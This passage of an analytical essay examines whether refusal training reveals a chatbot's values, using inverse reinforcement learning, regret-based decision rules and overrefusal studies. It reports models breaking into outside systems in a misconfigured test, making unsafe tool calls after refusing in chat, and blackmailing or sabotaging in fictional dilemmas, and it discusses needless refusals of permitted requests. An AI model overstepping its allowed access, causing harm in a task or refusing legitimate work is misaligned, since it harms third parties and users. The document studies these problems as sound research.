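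The experiment used one training run per model, and fetching a page is mild compared with sending money. But before this training, once the models had fetched the page for a harmful request, about 75% of their responses were harmful on average.

### Tasks in which refusing isn't the issue

The right response to B2 (the Python process) is to help, but some ways of helping are better than others. On a shared server, a careful answer stops one process, while a careless one might stop everyone's Python programs. An honest chatbot with access to the server would also say so if the command failed. Refusals of H1 and H2 don't show that the careful answer is better than the careless one, or that an honest report is better than a false one.

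A chatbot might have learned that harm to others matters, which would give it some reason to protect the other users' programs. Or it might have learned only to give a stock refusal to certain requests, which would give it no guidance about B2.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that learned to value a means more than its purpose. They rewarded it for opening chests, each of which needed a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Refusing is similarly a means of avoiding harm, and refusal-only data never include a case where avoiding harm requires something else.

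Research on whether broader lessons carry over to new situations has had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effect of training a model on documents meant to make it either more or less aligned with human values. This training took place midway through the model's development, before it was taught to reason through problems. The "misaligned" documents worsened its behaviour on tests that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, the two kinds of document led to similar scores. The documents weren't refusals, but the experiment shows that what a model learns can mainly affect its behaviour in situations that resemble its training material.

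In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, testers told Claude models that the environment was simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the environment was real and broke into outside systems. A rule about refusing hacking requests wouldn't have helped, because hacking was the assigned task. The models needed to care whose systems they were attacking. Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

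Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause, and these models had learned from far more than refusals, so the incidents aren't evidence against refusal training in particular. They do suggest that even much richer training can leave gaps of this kind. That December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI likewise called generalization the "fundamental challenge" of alignment, in a post quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026).

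Training against a specific failure can carry over to new situations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used and to longer test conversations. These methods aimed directly at each failure, whereas refusals of burglary contain no examples of honesty. Even direct training may not carry over. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on scenarios like those in a test improved the test result but not the results of separate audits, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*.

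### Would complete data prevent these failures?

If a perfect demonstrator had responded to every possible request, with every tool call among the options, no support would be missing. A chatbot that learned the demonstrator's choices exactly would then refuse to write the bank message, refuse to order the lock-picking tools, and choose the careful answer to B2. Missing support can therefore cause all three failures, but they could also have other causes that complete data would not remove.

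Some requests don't contain enough information. "Which week are the neighbours away?" might come from a burglar or from someone who has offered to water the plants. Suppose an answer is worth 2 points if the person is honest and −98 if they are a burglar, and refusing is worth 0. If a fraction *p* of the people who ask are burglars, answering is worth

*2(1 − p) − 98p = 2 − 100p*,

so the best response is to answer whenever *p* is below 2%. The demonstrator would answer, and would occasionally help a burglar. A chatbot that did the same would have learned the right rule.

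Limited ability is another possible cause. A model may misread a request in a language it knows poorly, or fail to work out that a plan would hurt someone. Langosco and colleagues classify such cases separately, as capability failures. When a CoinRun agent falls into lava, an observer can't tell whether it was heading for the coin or the wall. Rodríguez and colleagues' results count against this explanation for the tool experiments, because the models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests.

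Conflicting objectives probably explain more of the failures with tools. Developers also train models to follow instructions and finish tasks, which can conflict with refusing. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, Mistral made unsafe tool calls on 25% of the requests it had refused in chat when the system message was neutral, and on 49% when the message encouraged tool use. A safety reminder cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%. Since a few sentences can change the rate this much, the models must be able to withhold the calls.

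Cartagena and Teixeira mention similar evidence from ODCV-Bench, which tests whether models break rules under pressure to meet performance targets. Models recognized their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases, so they had the relevant knowledge.

Even with a complete record of choices, we couldn't predict how such a conflict ends, because the record wouldn't show how much better refusing is than placing the order. Suppose other training adds 5 points for completing a task. The chatbot will still refuse if refusing is better by 10 points, but it will place the order if refusing is better by only 3.

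Missing examples and conflicting objectives can also act together, and current experiments don't separate them well. Unsafe fetching dropped after Nawal and colleagues' training, but the refusals might have supplied missing information about harmful requests or strengthened the models' existing tendency to refuse. Nawal and colleagues propose comparing training on written refusals, on decisions about tools, and on both, with the same amount of training each time. If unsafe calls persisted after thorough training on tool decisions, missing examples would be a less likely explanation.

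The cause of the carelessness in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests is also uncertain. Newer Claude models showed less of the biased reasoning involved, and Anthropic has some evidence for its hypothesis that updated training environments caused the reduction. New environments can supply missing examples of when to stop, but they can also change how much a model gains by continuing.

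## Which additional evidence narrows the set of rewards?

Six reward functions fitted the refusals of H1 (the neighbour's lock) and H2 (the threat to a colleague): indifference, refuse always, avoid harm, avoid alarming words, prefer short replies, and avoid blame for the provider. New evidence is useful if it rules out some of these, and a developer can work out which ones before paying anyone to collect it.

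### What each example removes

Assume again that the demonstrator could have refused, helped in part or answered in full, and chose the best response.

| New example | Reward functions it removes | Reward functions left |
|---|---|---|
| H1 again in different words, refused | None | All six |
| A fake message from a bank asking for a customer's PIN, refused | Avoid alarming words | The other five |
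| B2 (the Python process), answered in a paragraph | Refuse always, avoid alarming words, prefer short replies | Indifference, avoid harm, avoid blame |
| B1 (the locked shed), answered in full | Refuse always, prefer short replies, avoid blame | Indifference, avoid harm, avoid alarming words |

Another refusal of H1 doesn't rule out any of the six rewards, because refusing H1 is a best response under all of them. A refusal can still be informative if the request is different enough. The bank message contains no alarming words, so a demonstrator who only avoided such words would have written it instead of refusing.

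The demonstrator's answer to B2 rules out three reward functions if it is at least a paragraph long. A single command might be shorter than a refusal, in which case "prefer short replies" would still fit the evidence.

"Avoid harm" and "avoid blame" both favour answering B2, so we need a request on which they conflict to tell them apart. B1 is such a request if explaining how to open a lock would embarrass the company, but that is debatable. A request to summarise customers' complaints about the company is a clearer test. A frank summary harms no one but embarrasses the company, so a demonstrator who writes one is not just avoiding blame.

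Indifference is consistent with every row, since someone who doesn't care could have made any of these choices. But this depends on our assumption of a perfect chooser. Under the softmax model, an indifferent demonstrator would pick each of the three responses a third of the time. The chance of refusing ten times in a row would be 1 in 59,049, so repeated refusals of H1 would be evidence against indifference.

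Softmax also makes the other removals less final. If "avoid alarming words" gave B2 a refusal margin of 3, the demonstrator would still answer about 5% of the time when the only alternative was refusing. It would give three independent answers in a row about once in 10,000 tries.

Answers to B1 and B2 rule out all of the six functions except "avoid harm" and indifference, but those six were only examples. Of the 144 combinations of rankings that fit the two refusals, 48 remain after a full answer to B2 and 16 after full answers to both. (A comparison in which a full answer to B2 beats a refusal would leave 72, because it doesn't rank partial help.) All 16 give the right response to these four requests, but they don't settle the right response to a fifth.

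### Choosing the next request

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity that more experiments can remove from ambiguity that will always remain. Adding a constant to every reward, or measuring rewards in different units, never changes what a perfect chooser does, so no experiment can detect it. They argue that this ambiguity is harmless. The rest comes from watching the demonstrator in too few environments.

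In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, which is on the way. Moving the walls changes the distances to x and y, which makes it possible to tell these cases apart. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then it values y, and the distances show roughly how much.

If Amin and Singh can design any environment, they need only about log(*d*/*ε*) environments to find the rewards of *d* situations to within *ε*, apart from the harmless ambiguity. If they must choose from a limited list, they use a greedy method, picking at each step the environment that would remove the most reward functions if the agent responded in the least informative way. This method needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan to come close to that plan's guarantee.

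We can apply the same rule to the six functions:

- **H1 reworded** might remove none, because the demonstrator will probably refuse again.
- **The bank message** removes at least one.
- **B2** removes at least two. If the demonstrator refuses it, "avoid harm" and "avoid blame" go and the other four stay.
- **B1** removes at least three. A full answer removes three, as the table shows. A refusal removes "avoid harm" and "avoid alarming words", which favour a full answer, and "avoid blame", which favours partial help. Partial help removes four, leaving only "avoid blame" and indifference.

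By this rule, B1 is the best request to show first, because any response to it removes at least three functions, while a refusal of B2 removes only two. The rule depends on listing the candidate functions in advance, so it can't account for one that nobody thought of.

Amin and Singh tested their approach on mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points.

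### Putting a price on a refusal

Well-chosen requests can show which response is best, but not by how much. The margin in favor of refusing matters when refusing conflicts with another objective, such as finishing a task. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) measure such margins in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known reward to the unknown one and finding the point at which the demonstrator switches choices.

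Suppose we know that the margin for H1 is between 0 and 16, and we offer the demonstrator a bonus for answering in full:

| Bonus for answering | Demonstrator's choice | Possible refusal margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Refuse | 8 to 16 |
| 12 | Answer | 8 to 12 |
| 10 | Refuse | 10 to 12 |
| 11 | Answer | 10 to 11 |

Four choices narrow the range from 16 points to 1, and each further choice halves it again. No number of ordinary refusals would have put an upper limit on the margin. For B1, where the demonstrator probably prefers to answer, we could penalize answering instead.

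In Amin and colleagues' theorem, each demonstration reveals the choice in every situation at once, so about log(1/*ε*) demonstrations are enough, however many situations there are. An annotator who handles one request at a time would need a separate search for each request.

The bonus also has to be in the same units as the reward. If someone refuses to write a threat for £500, we learn that their objection outweighs £500, but not how to convert that amount into units of a chatbot's reward. Testing H1 safely is also awkward, because if the demonstrator knows that nobody will receive the burglary instructions, writing them harms no one, and the experiment measures the margin for a harmless act instead of a harmful one.

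Amin and colleagues also consider the case where nobody chooses the tasks. A learner proposes what to do, and a person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the proposal is worse by more than *ε*. If the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features, their algorithm needs at most on the order of *d*² log(*d*/*ε*) corrections, whatever order the tasks arrive in. If every task is H1, the learner copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and learns nothing further about the reward. It would learn much more from being corrected after wrongly refusing B1.

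### Changing what happens after a refusal

An experimenter can change how much the user loses from a refusal, instead of paying the demonstrator. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, provides the theory for demonstrators who follow the softmax rule and weigh both the immediate reward of each choice and the value of what comes next.

Write *f(s, a)* for the reward of response *a* in situation *s*, and *π(a | s)* for the probability of that response. *T(s′ | s, a)* is the chance that situation *s′* follows, *λ* measures how random the choices are, and *γ* is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Cao and colleagues first prove that one environment is never enough. We can pick any value *v(s)* for each situation, and the reward

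*f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)*

will produce exactly the observed choices. For the four requests, there are 12 rewards to find. The three probabilities for each request add up to one, so they provide only two independent facts, or eight in total. That leaves four free numbers, one per request.

Their main theorem is that two environments can be enough. If two demonstrators have the same reward function but face sufficiently different environments, their choice probabilities together determine the reward up to a single constant. The environments are sufficiently different if the equation

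*w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)*

can hold for every situation and response only when at least one of the functions *w* and *w̃* is constant. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment.

When each conversation ends after one response, the future doesn't matter, so both discount factors are zero. The equation then reduces to *w* = *w̃*, which any function can satisfy, so the condition fails. The condition can hold only if something after the response varies.

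Suppose B1's owner can get a locksmith within an hour in one environment but must wait until Monday in the other. The refusal is the same in both, but it hurts the user more in the second. If the demonstrator refuses 50% of the time in the first and 12% in the second, the log-odds of refusing fall from 0 to about −2. At unit temperature, the demonstrator therefore treats the longer wait as a loss of about 2 points, after discounting.

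This experiment separates reward functions that depend on the user's situation from those that don't. The refusal rate wouldn't change with the length of the wait under "refuse always", "avoid alarming words" or "prefer short replies". It would change under "avoid harm" if being locked out counts as harm, and under "avoid blame" if stranded owners complain in public.

However, one such pair of outcomes doesn't determine every reward. Comparing the locksmith with the wait until Monday shows how the demonstrator values those two outcomes, but not how they value a conversation about H2. If the two environments have the same discount factor and differ only in what follows a refusal, the theorem's condition requires those differences to link every situation to every other. This would happen if refused users always repeated their request in one environment and always moved on to the next request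 on a fixed circular list in the other.

The theorem also assumes that we know the probability of every response in every situation and that none is zero. Refusals of H1 and H2 satisfy neither assumption. And if the two environments barely differ, a small error in the measured refusal rates can cause a large error in the reward.

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) ask when a single environment contains enough variation to identify the reward. They mostly study softmax demonstrators who act for a fixed number of steps in environments where each choice determines what happens next.

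In some settings, conversations always alternate between a question and a follow-up. If we add 5 points to every response to a question and subtract 5 from every response to a follow-up, every four-turn conversation keeps the same total, so we can't detect the change from the demonstrator's choices. If users can also repeat a question, some conversations contain three questions and one follow-up. Their totals rise by 10, which would affect the demonstrator's choices.

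More generally, suppose that any choice in any situation can eventually lead to any other. Kim and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon then determines the rewards up to a constant if and only if the lengths of all possible loops have no common factor above 1. A loop of length one meets this condition, so they advise researchers who study mice in a maze to let the mouse stay still. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to let a refused user ask again.

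Many requests to a chatbot have the opposite structure, because the next one comes from a different person whatever the chatbot did. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the next situation is completely random. Adding 10 points to the reward for one situation doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent can't do anything to reach or avoid that situation.

### Scoring every refusal as zero

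Economists who study dynamic discrete choice, where choices affect later ones, often avoid these experiments by assuming the reward of one action in each situation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, calls that action an anchor. In Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the modeller supplies its cost in advance. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that fixing the anchor's reward in every situation determines all the other rewards, if we know the choice probabilities, the discount factor and what each action leads to.

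Refusing is a natural anchor for a chatbot because it is possible for every request. If we set *r(x, refuse)* to zero for all requests, then at unit temperature and with no later turns to consider,

*r(x, answer in full) = log [P(answer in full) / P(refuse)] = −m(x)*.

To see what this assumes, compare two reward functions:

| | H1: refuse | H1: answer | B1: refuse | B1: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
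| Every refusal scores zero | 0 | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| Refusing the shed owner is a loss | 0 | −6 | −3 | 0 |

The refusal margins are 6 and −3 in both rows, so the two functions predict the same choices. Under both, answering B1 is 3 points better than refusing it. Kang describes the anchor as a "normalization, not a restriction", which is correct for predicting choices within a request.

Scoring every refusal as zero becomes a real assumption when we compare requests. Suppose a company whose chatbot refuses B1 is deciding whether to advertise to people who have lost their shed keys. Attracting another owner and turning them away loses no points in the top row but 3 points in the bottom row. If every refusal scores zero, turning away a stranded owner is exactly as good as turning away a burglar, which few people would accept.

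An anchor can't replace missing choices either. If nobody has responded to B1, knowing that a refusal scores zero doesn't constrain the reward for answering B1.

Ratings can supply some of what the anchor assumes. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, model the reward of a response as a bell curve with a mean *r* and a spread *s*, to allow for disagreement between people. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because we could add a constant to every mean, or double every mean and spread, without changing any prediction. Fang and colleagues therefore add two labels, which record whether a response clears a low bar *τ₁* and a high bar *τ₂*. They prove that

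*s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)* and *r = τ₁ + s z₁*,

where *z₁* and *z₂* are the shares of labels above each bar, converted to standard deviations of a normal curve.

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 98% of raters place a refusal of H1 above the low bar and 84% place it above the high one, its mean reward is about 2. If those figures are 50% and 16% for a refusal of B1, its mean reward is about 0. The spread is about 1 in both cases. The two refusals therefore differ by about 2 points, a difference that a zero anchor would have hidden.

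This works only if raters hold every request to the same standard, and only for responses like those they rated. Fang and colleagues also found that existing preference datasets often lack such labels, so they generated theirs with other reward models and with language models acting as judges. These labels reflect the values of the models that produced them, and those models may make the same mistakes about refusals.

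### Do stated reasons identify values?

A demonstrator can also explain a refusal. If true, the explanation "I won't help, because someone else lives behind that door" would rule out every reward function except "avoid harm", even with no harmless examples. But a tired contractor can paste stock reasons as easily as stock refusals, and a company worried about embarrassment may prefer to say it is worried about harm.

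Ordinary training also treats a refusal with an explanation as a longer response to H1 and doesn't take the reason as testimony. Choosing that response still implies no inequality about B1, so the reason can affect B1 only through the way the network generalizes.

Kim and Kim measured this effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on different versions of the same refusals. Generic reasons mention "this kind of behavior", while request-specific ones name the action, such as counterfeiting money. The last column gives results on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct:

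| Training responses to harmful requests | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and reasons | 39% | 2%, 2% |
| Refusal sentence only | 48% | 3%, 2% |
| Generic reasons only | 66% | 3%, 2% |
| Reasons only, as first written | 71% | 2%, 6% |
| Request-specific reasons only | 80% | 4%, 5% |

The gain from 66% to 80% suggests that the content of a reason matters, since neither version contains a refusal sentence. Length doesn't explain the advantage of reasons. When Kim and Kim cut each explanation to its first sentence, about the length of a refusal sentence, the models still answered many more harmless requests than models trained on refusal sentences alone.

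They also removed words from harmless prompts to see which ones most affected the start of the response. For the model trained on reasons alone, the influential words were relevant to the meaning of the request in 78 of 79 XSTest prompts. For the model trained on refusal sentences and reasons, this was true of only 7, and in 48 the influential words only sounded risky. Training on reasons alone seems to have moved the model away from a rule of avoiding alarming words.

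Other results in the same experiments are hard to explain if the model was learning values from the reasons. Adding reasons to a refusal sentence lowered the share of harmless prompts the model answered from 48% to 39%, and the share also fell in two of the other three models tested. Opening every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" undid most of the benefit of dropping the refusal sentence, even though the greeting didn't change the reasons. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from removing repetitive text that the model would otherwise imitate.

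Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide better evidence that giving reasons can affect which value a model learns. They used demonstrations of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, that could reflect a liking for either affordable or American things. They first trained one model on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and another on documents that explained them by American values, then fine-tuned both on the same demonstrations. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

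The documents determined which of two explanations that fit the evidence each model adopted, whereas refusals of H1 do not determine this. But the documents would have had the same effect if they were false. At most one of the explanations could fully explain why a real person liked cream cheese, and the models had no way to check. This doesn't matter much when developers are specifying the values they want a model to have, but when they want to discover a demonstrator's values, they depend on the accuracy of whoever wrote the stated reason.

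Reasons also help in less artificial tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
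| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning added | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of cases, larger set | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

All the test-like training cases showed the model behaving well, so the drop from 15% to 3% came from better responses, not from a different choice of action. The advice data matched the largest set of test-like cases with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though in that data the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader alignment assessment.

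The quality of that advice mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's explanation of how it wants Claude to behave and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. Rewriting could improve both the advice and the reasons for it, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and they described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions. Copying an action from the training text can't explain this result, though the models might have been imitating a type of character.

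Kutasov and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorized the constitution without adopting it. Models that recalled it better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had absorbed more than the wording. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap. To find out whether a model has adopted a reason for refusing H1, a developer still has to test it on requests like B1, where that reason calls for an answer.

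## How should a system act while its reward is still ambiguous?

A chatbot has to respond to requests even while several reward functions still fit its training data. Suppose a user asks how to unlock the phone of a parent who has just died, and the developer has only demonstrated refusals like those of H1 (the neighbour's lock) and H2 (the threat to a colleague). The chatbot could help partially by explaining how relatives can ask the manufacturer for access, or answer fully by explaining how to get past the lock screen.

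### One request, three rules

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the identified set has only two reward functions left in it. One treats the request as harmful and the other treats it as harmless:

| Response | Reward if harmful | Reward if harmless | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Help in part | −2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Answer in full | −10 | 10 | −10 | 10 |

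The worst-case rule picks the response whose worst reward is highest. It refuses, because refusing can't score below zero.

Regret is the gap between a response's reward and the best reward available under the same reward function. Refusing a harmless request has a regret of 10, because a full answer would have earned 10. Helping in part has a regret of 2 if the request is harmful and 4 if it is harmless. The regret rule picks the response with the smallest maximum regret, which here is helping in part. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, trace this rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They prefer it to the worst-case rule, which they find too conservative, because a low reward adds regret only if another response would have earned more.

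The expected-value rule needs a probability *p* that the request is harmful. The three responses are then worth:

- 0 for refusing
- 6 − 8*p* for helping in part
- 10 − 20*p* for answering in full

The best choice is to answer in full if *p* is below 1/3, help in part if it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and refuse if it is above 3/4. The system has to get *p* from something other than the refusals of H1 and H2.

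### A limit on the loss

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the regret rule to other uses of a learned reward. An application consists of a set of possible outputs and a loss *L(r, x)*, which is the cost of choosing output *x* if *r* is the true reward. Their robust choice is the *x* that makes

*max L(r, x)*, taken over all *r* in the feasible set *R*,

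as small as possible. They call the resulting number the uninformativeness of the feedback for that application. The true reward is somewhere in the feasible set, so the true loss can't exceed this number.

When the reward is used to choose how to act, the loss is regret, and the robust choice is the one with the smallest maximum regret. For the phone request, that choice is to help in part, which has a regret of at most 4. A developer who can't accept a regret of 4 needs more evidence.

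Skalse and colleagues' test of whether an ambiguity is tolerable gives only a yes or a no. An ambiguity fails the test if two reward functions that fit the data favour different responses, even if the wrong response would be almost as good as the right one. Lazzati and Metelli's number measures how much worse the wrong choice could be.

The rule also allows random choices. If the chatbot gave a full answer one time in six and partial help otherwise, its expected regret would be about 3.3 whether the request was harmful or harmless. This lowers the worst-case expected regret, but one in six harmful requests would get full instructions.

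Rob-ReL, the algorithm Lazzati and Metelli analyse in detail, estimates how much better one way of behaving is than another by finding the largest and smallest differences that the feasible rewards allow and returning the midpoint. In a simulated driving example, the feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of 1.64. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, Rob-ReL's error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen *ε*, with high probability. The proof assumes that some reward function satisfies every constraint by a positive margin.

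The same approach can estimate refusal margins. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Lazzati and Metelli assume, the margin for H1 is between 0 and 1, and the margin for B1, the locked shed, is between −1 and 1. The robust estimates are 0.5 for H1, with an error of at most 0.5, and 0 for B1, with an error of at most 1.

### Do the points mean the same thing?

All three rules compare points from one reward function with points from another, but a perfect demonstrator's choices don't reveal the units of either. Here is what happens if we rescale only the function that treats the phone request as harmless:

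| Rewards if harmless | Smallest maximum regret | Answer in full if *p* is below | Refuse if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | Refuse | 5% | 23% |
| As given | Help in part | 33% | 75% |
| Multiplied by 10 | Answer in full | 83% | 97% |

No choice the demonstrator could make would distinguish these rows, yet the regret rule gives a different response in each one.

The worst-case rule refuses in all three rows, but it has a different weakness, because adding a constant to one reward function can change its choice. If we add 20 points to every response under the function that treats the request as harmful, its rewards for refusing, helping in part and answering in full become 20, 18 and 10. The worst rewards across the two functions are then 0, 6 and 10, so this rule, the most cautious of the three, answers in full. It refused before only because both functions scored a refusal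 as zero, an anchor that economists often assume.

Limiting all rewards to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, makes the calculation possible but doesn't show that the range is right. In another 2025 paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli point out that the worst-case loss is infinite without some limit on rewards, and that the bias introduced by a particular limit is unclear. They also show that weighting every reward in a range equally can favour some behaviours over others.

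A developer therefore has to judge, without help from the refusals, how bad wrongful help is compared with a wrongful refusal.

### How caution causes overrefusal

If we know nothing about the phone request, none of the three rules favours refusing. If each response could be worth anything from −10 to 10, all three responses have the same worst reward and the same largest regret. Averaging doesn't favour refusing either. The averaged reward that Lazzati and Metelli derive for a perfect demonstrator is 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for the alternatives, but their algorithm gives every action the same score in situations the demonstrator never faced.

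Caution favours refusing only if something makes refusing look safer, such as the assumption that a refusal is always worth zero. If an answer could then be worth anything from −10 to 10, a system that follows the worst-case rule refuses.

Another possibility is to stay close to the data, commonly by subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward of any response that the data barely cover. Suppose the estimated rewards are 3 for answering the phone request and 0 for refusing it. The data contain thousands of refusals, which the method treats as one kind of response, so it subtracts only 0.1 from refusing. The data contain no answers, so it subtracts 5 from answering. Refusing now scores −0.1 and answering scores −2, so the chatbot refuses even though answering had the higher estimated reward. Adding more refusals to the data would shrink the penalty for refusing but leave the penalty for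 answering unchanged.

This happens because the method counts refusals of other requests as support for refusing this one. If it counted support separately for each request, refusing and answering would be equally unfamiliar and the penalties would cancel out.

Experiments with system messages show how caution can increase refusals without improving a model's judgment. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests with different instructions. They separated a model's ability to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, *d′*, from its reluctance to refuse, *c*. In their model, the refusal rates are

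- *Φ(d′/2 − c)* for unsafe requests, and
- *Φ(−d′/2 − c)* for safe ones,

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. Average *c* was 0.553 with instructions that put answering first and 0.302 with instructions that put refusing first, and it moved in the same direction in all 13 models. Effects on *d′* were smaller and less consistent. If *d′* stayed at 2.4, this change in *c* would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The experiment changed instructions rather than training, and it tested the three leading commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

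### When extra refusals are worth it

The strongest argument for accepting overrefusal is that some harm is severe and irreversible. A user who gets a needless refusal can try again or look elsewhere, and the developer can correct the mistake later, but nobody can take back instructions for a biological weapon. The worst-case rule also doesn't depend on estimates of *p*, which are least reliable for requests unlike any in the data.

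But a system doesn't need the worst-case rule to guard against severe harm. The regret and expected-value rules also become cautious when the stakes are high, and they still help when the stakes are low. Suppose partial help with a harmful request were worth −200 and a full answer −1,000, with the other rewards unchanged. The regret rule would now refuse, and the expected-value rule would refuse whenever *p* was above about 3%.

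The worst-case rule can't make that distinction because it ignores both the probability of harm and the size of the benefit, which makes it hard to defend for ordinary requests. A system following it would refuse the phone request even if the chance of harm were one in a billion, and would refuse B2 (the Python process) for as long as "avoid alarming words" remained in the identified set.

A single refusal can also stop an entire automated protein-design pipeline when a language model is running it, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench*. They gave 19 models the same 141 research prompts, with targets ranging from ordinary human proteins to dangerous toxins. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%, and the models that refused most weren't always the best at telling the risk levels apart. Grok 4.20 was the best at this but ranked only seventh for refusals. Claude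 Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at telling the levels apart, and no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.

### From refusing to partial help

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, moves in the direction that the regret rule suggests. As *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains, graders give each response a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

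*r = h × s*.

A response can earn helpfulness points by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores close to zero, and training no longer favours it by default. But the product of the safety and helpfulness scores never falls below zero, so a dangerous answer scores no worse than a useless one.

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 Thinking with its predecessor o3, which differed in many other ways. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

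| Model | Judged safe | Judged more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness judgments were ties. On biology prompts, the controlled safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored roughly half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7% carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

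This training doesn't recover values from refusals. OpenAI wrote down what counts as unsafe, and the safety grader applied that policy to each response.

Later evidence suggests that partial help is often less safe than it looks. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks and tested 20 models on them. On the ambiguous versions, an automated grader judged 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When models turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, 19% of the answers were unsafe. The models chose how to respond, so some of the difference may come from which requests got each type of answer.

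The result matters for the choice between rules, because the expected-value rule would never choose partial help with the phone if it did as much harm as a full answer. Explaining the manufacturer's process for bereaved relatives is safer than giving a vague account of how people defeat lock screens, which could still help a thief.

For 25% of the ambiguous requests on average, paraphrasing also changed whether the response was safe. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score for safe helpfulness, at only 0.56 out of 1. When it gave an unsafe answer, it could often correctly classify the request, if asked separately, as one that called for a limited response or a refusal.

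### Asking a question first

Now suppose the developer would want the chatbot to help a bereaved child but not a thief, and the chatbot can't tell which is asking. The rewards are the same as before, but the chatbot has a fourth response, to ask whose phone it is. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) values a question by how much its answer improves what happens next.

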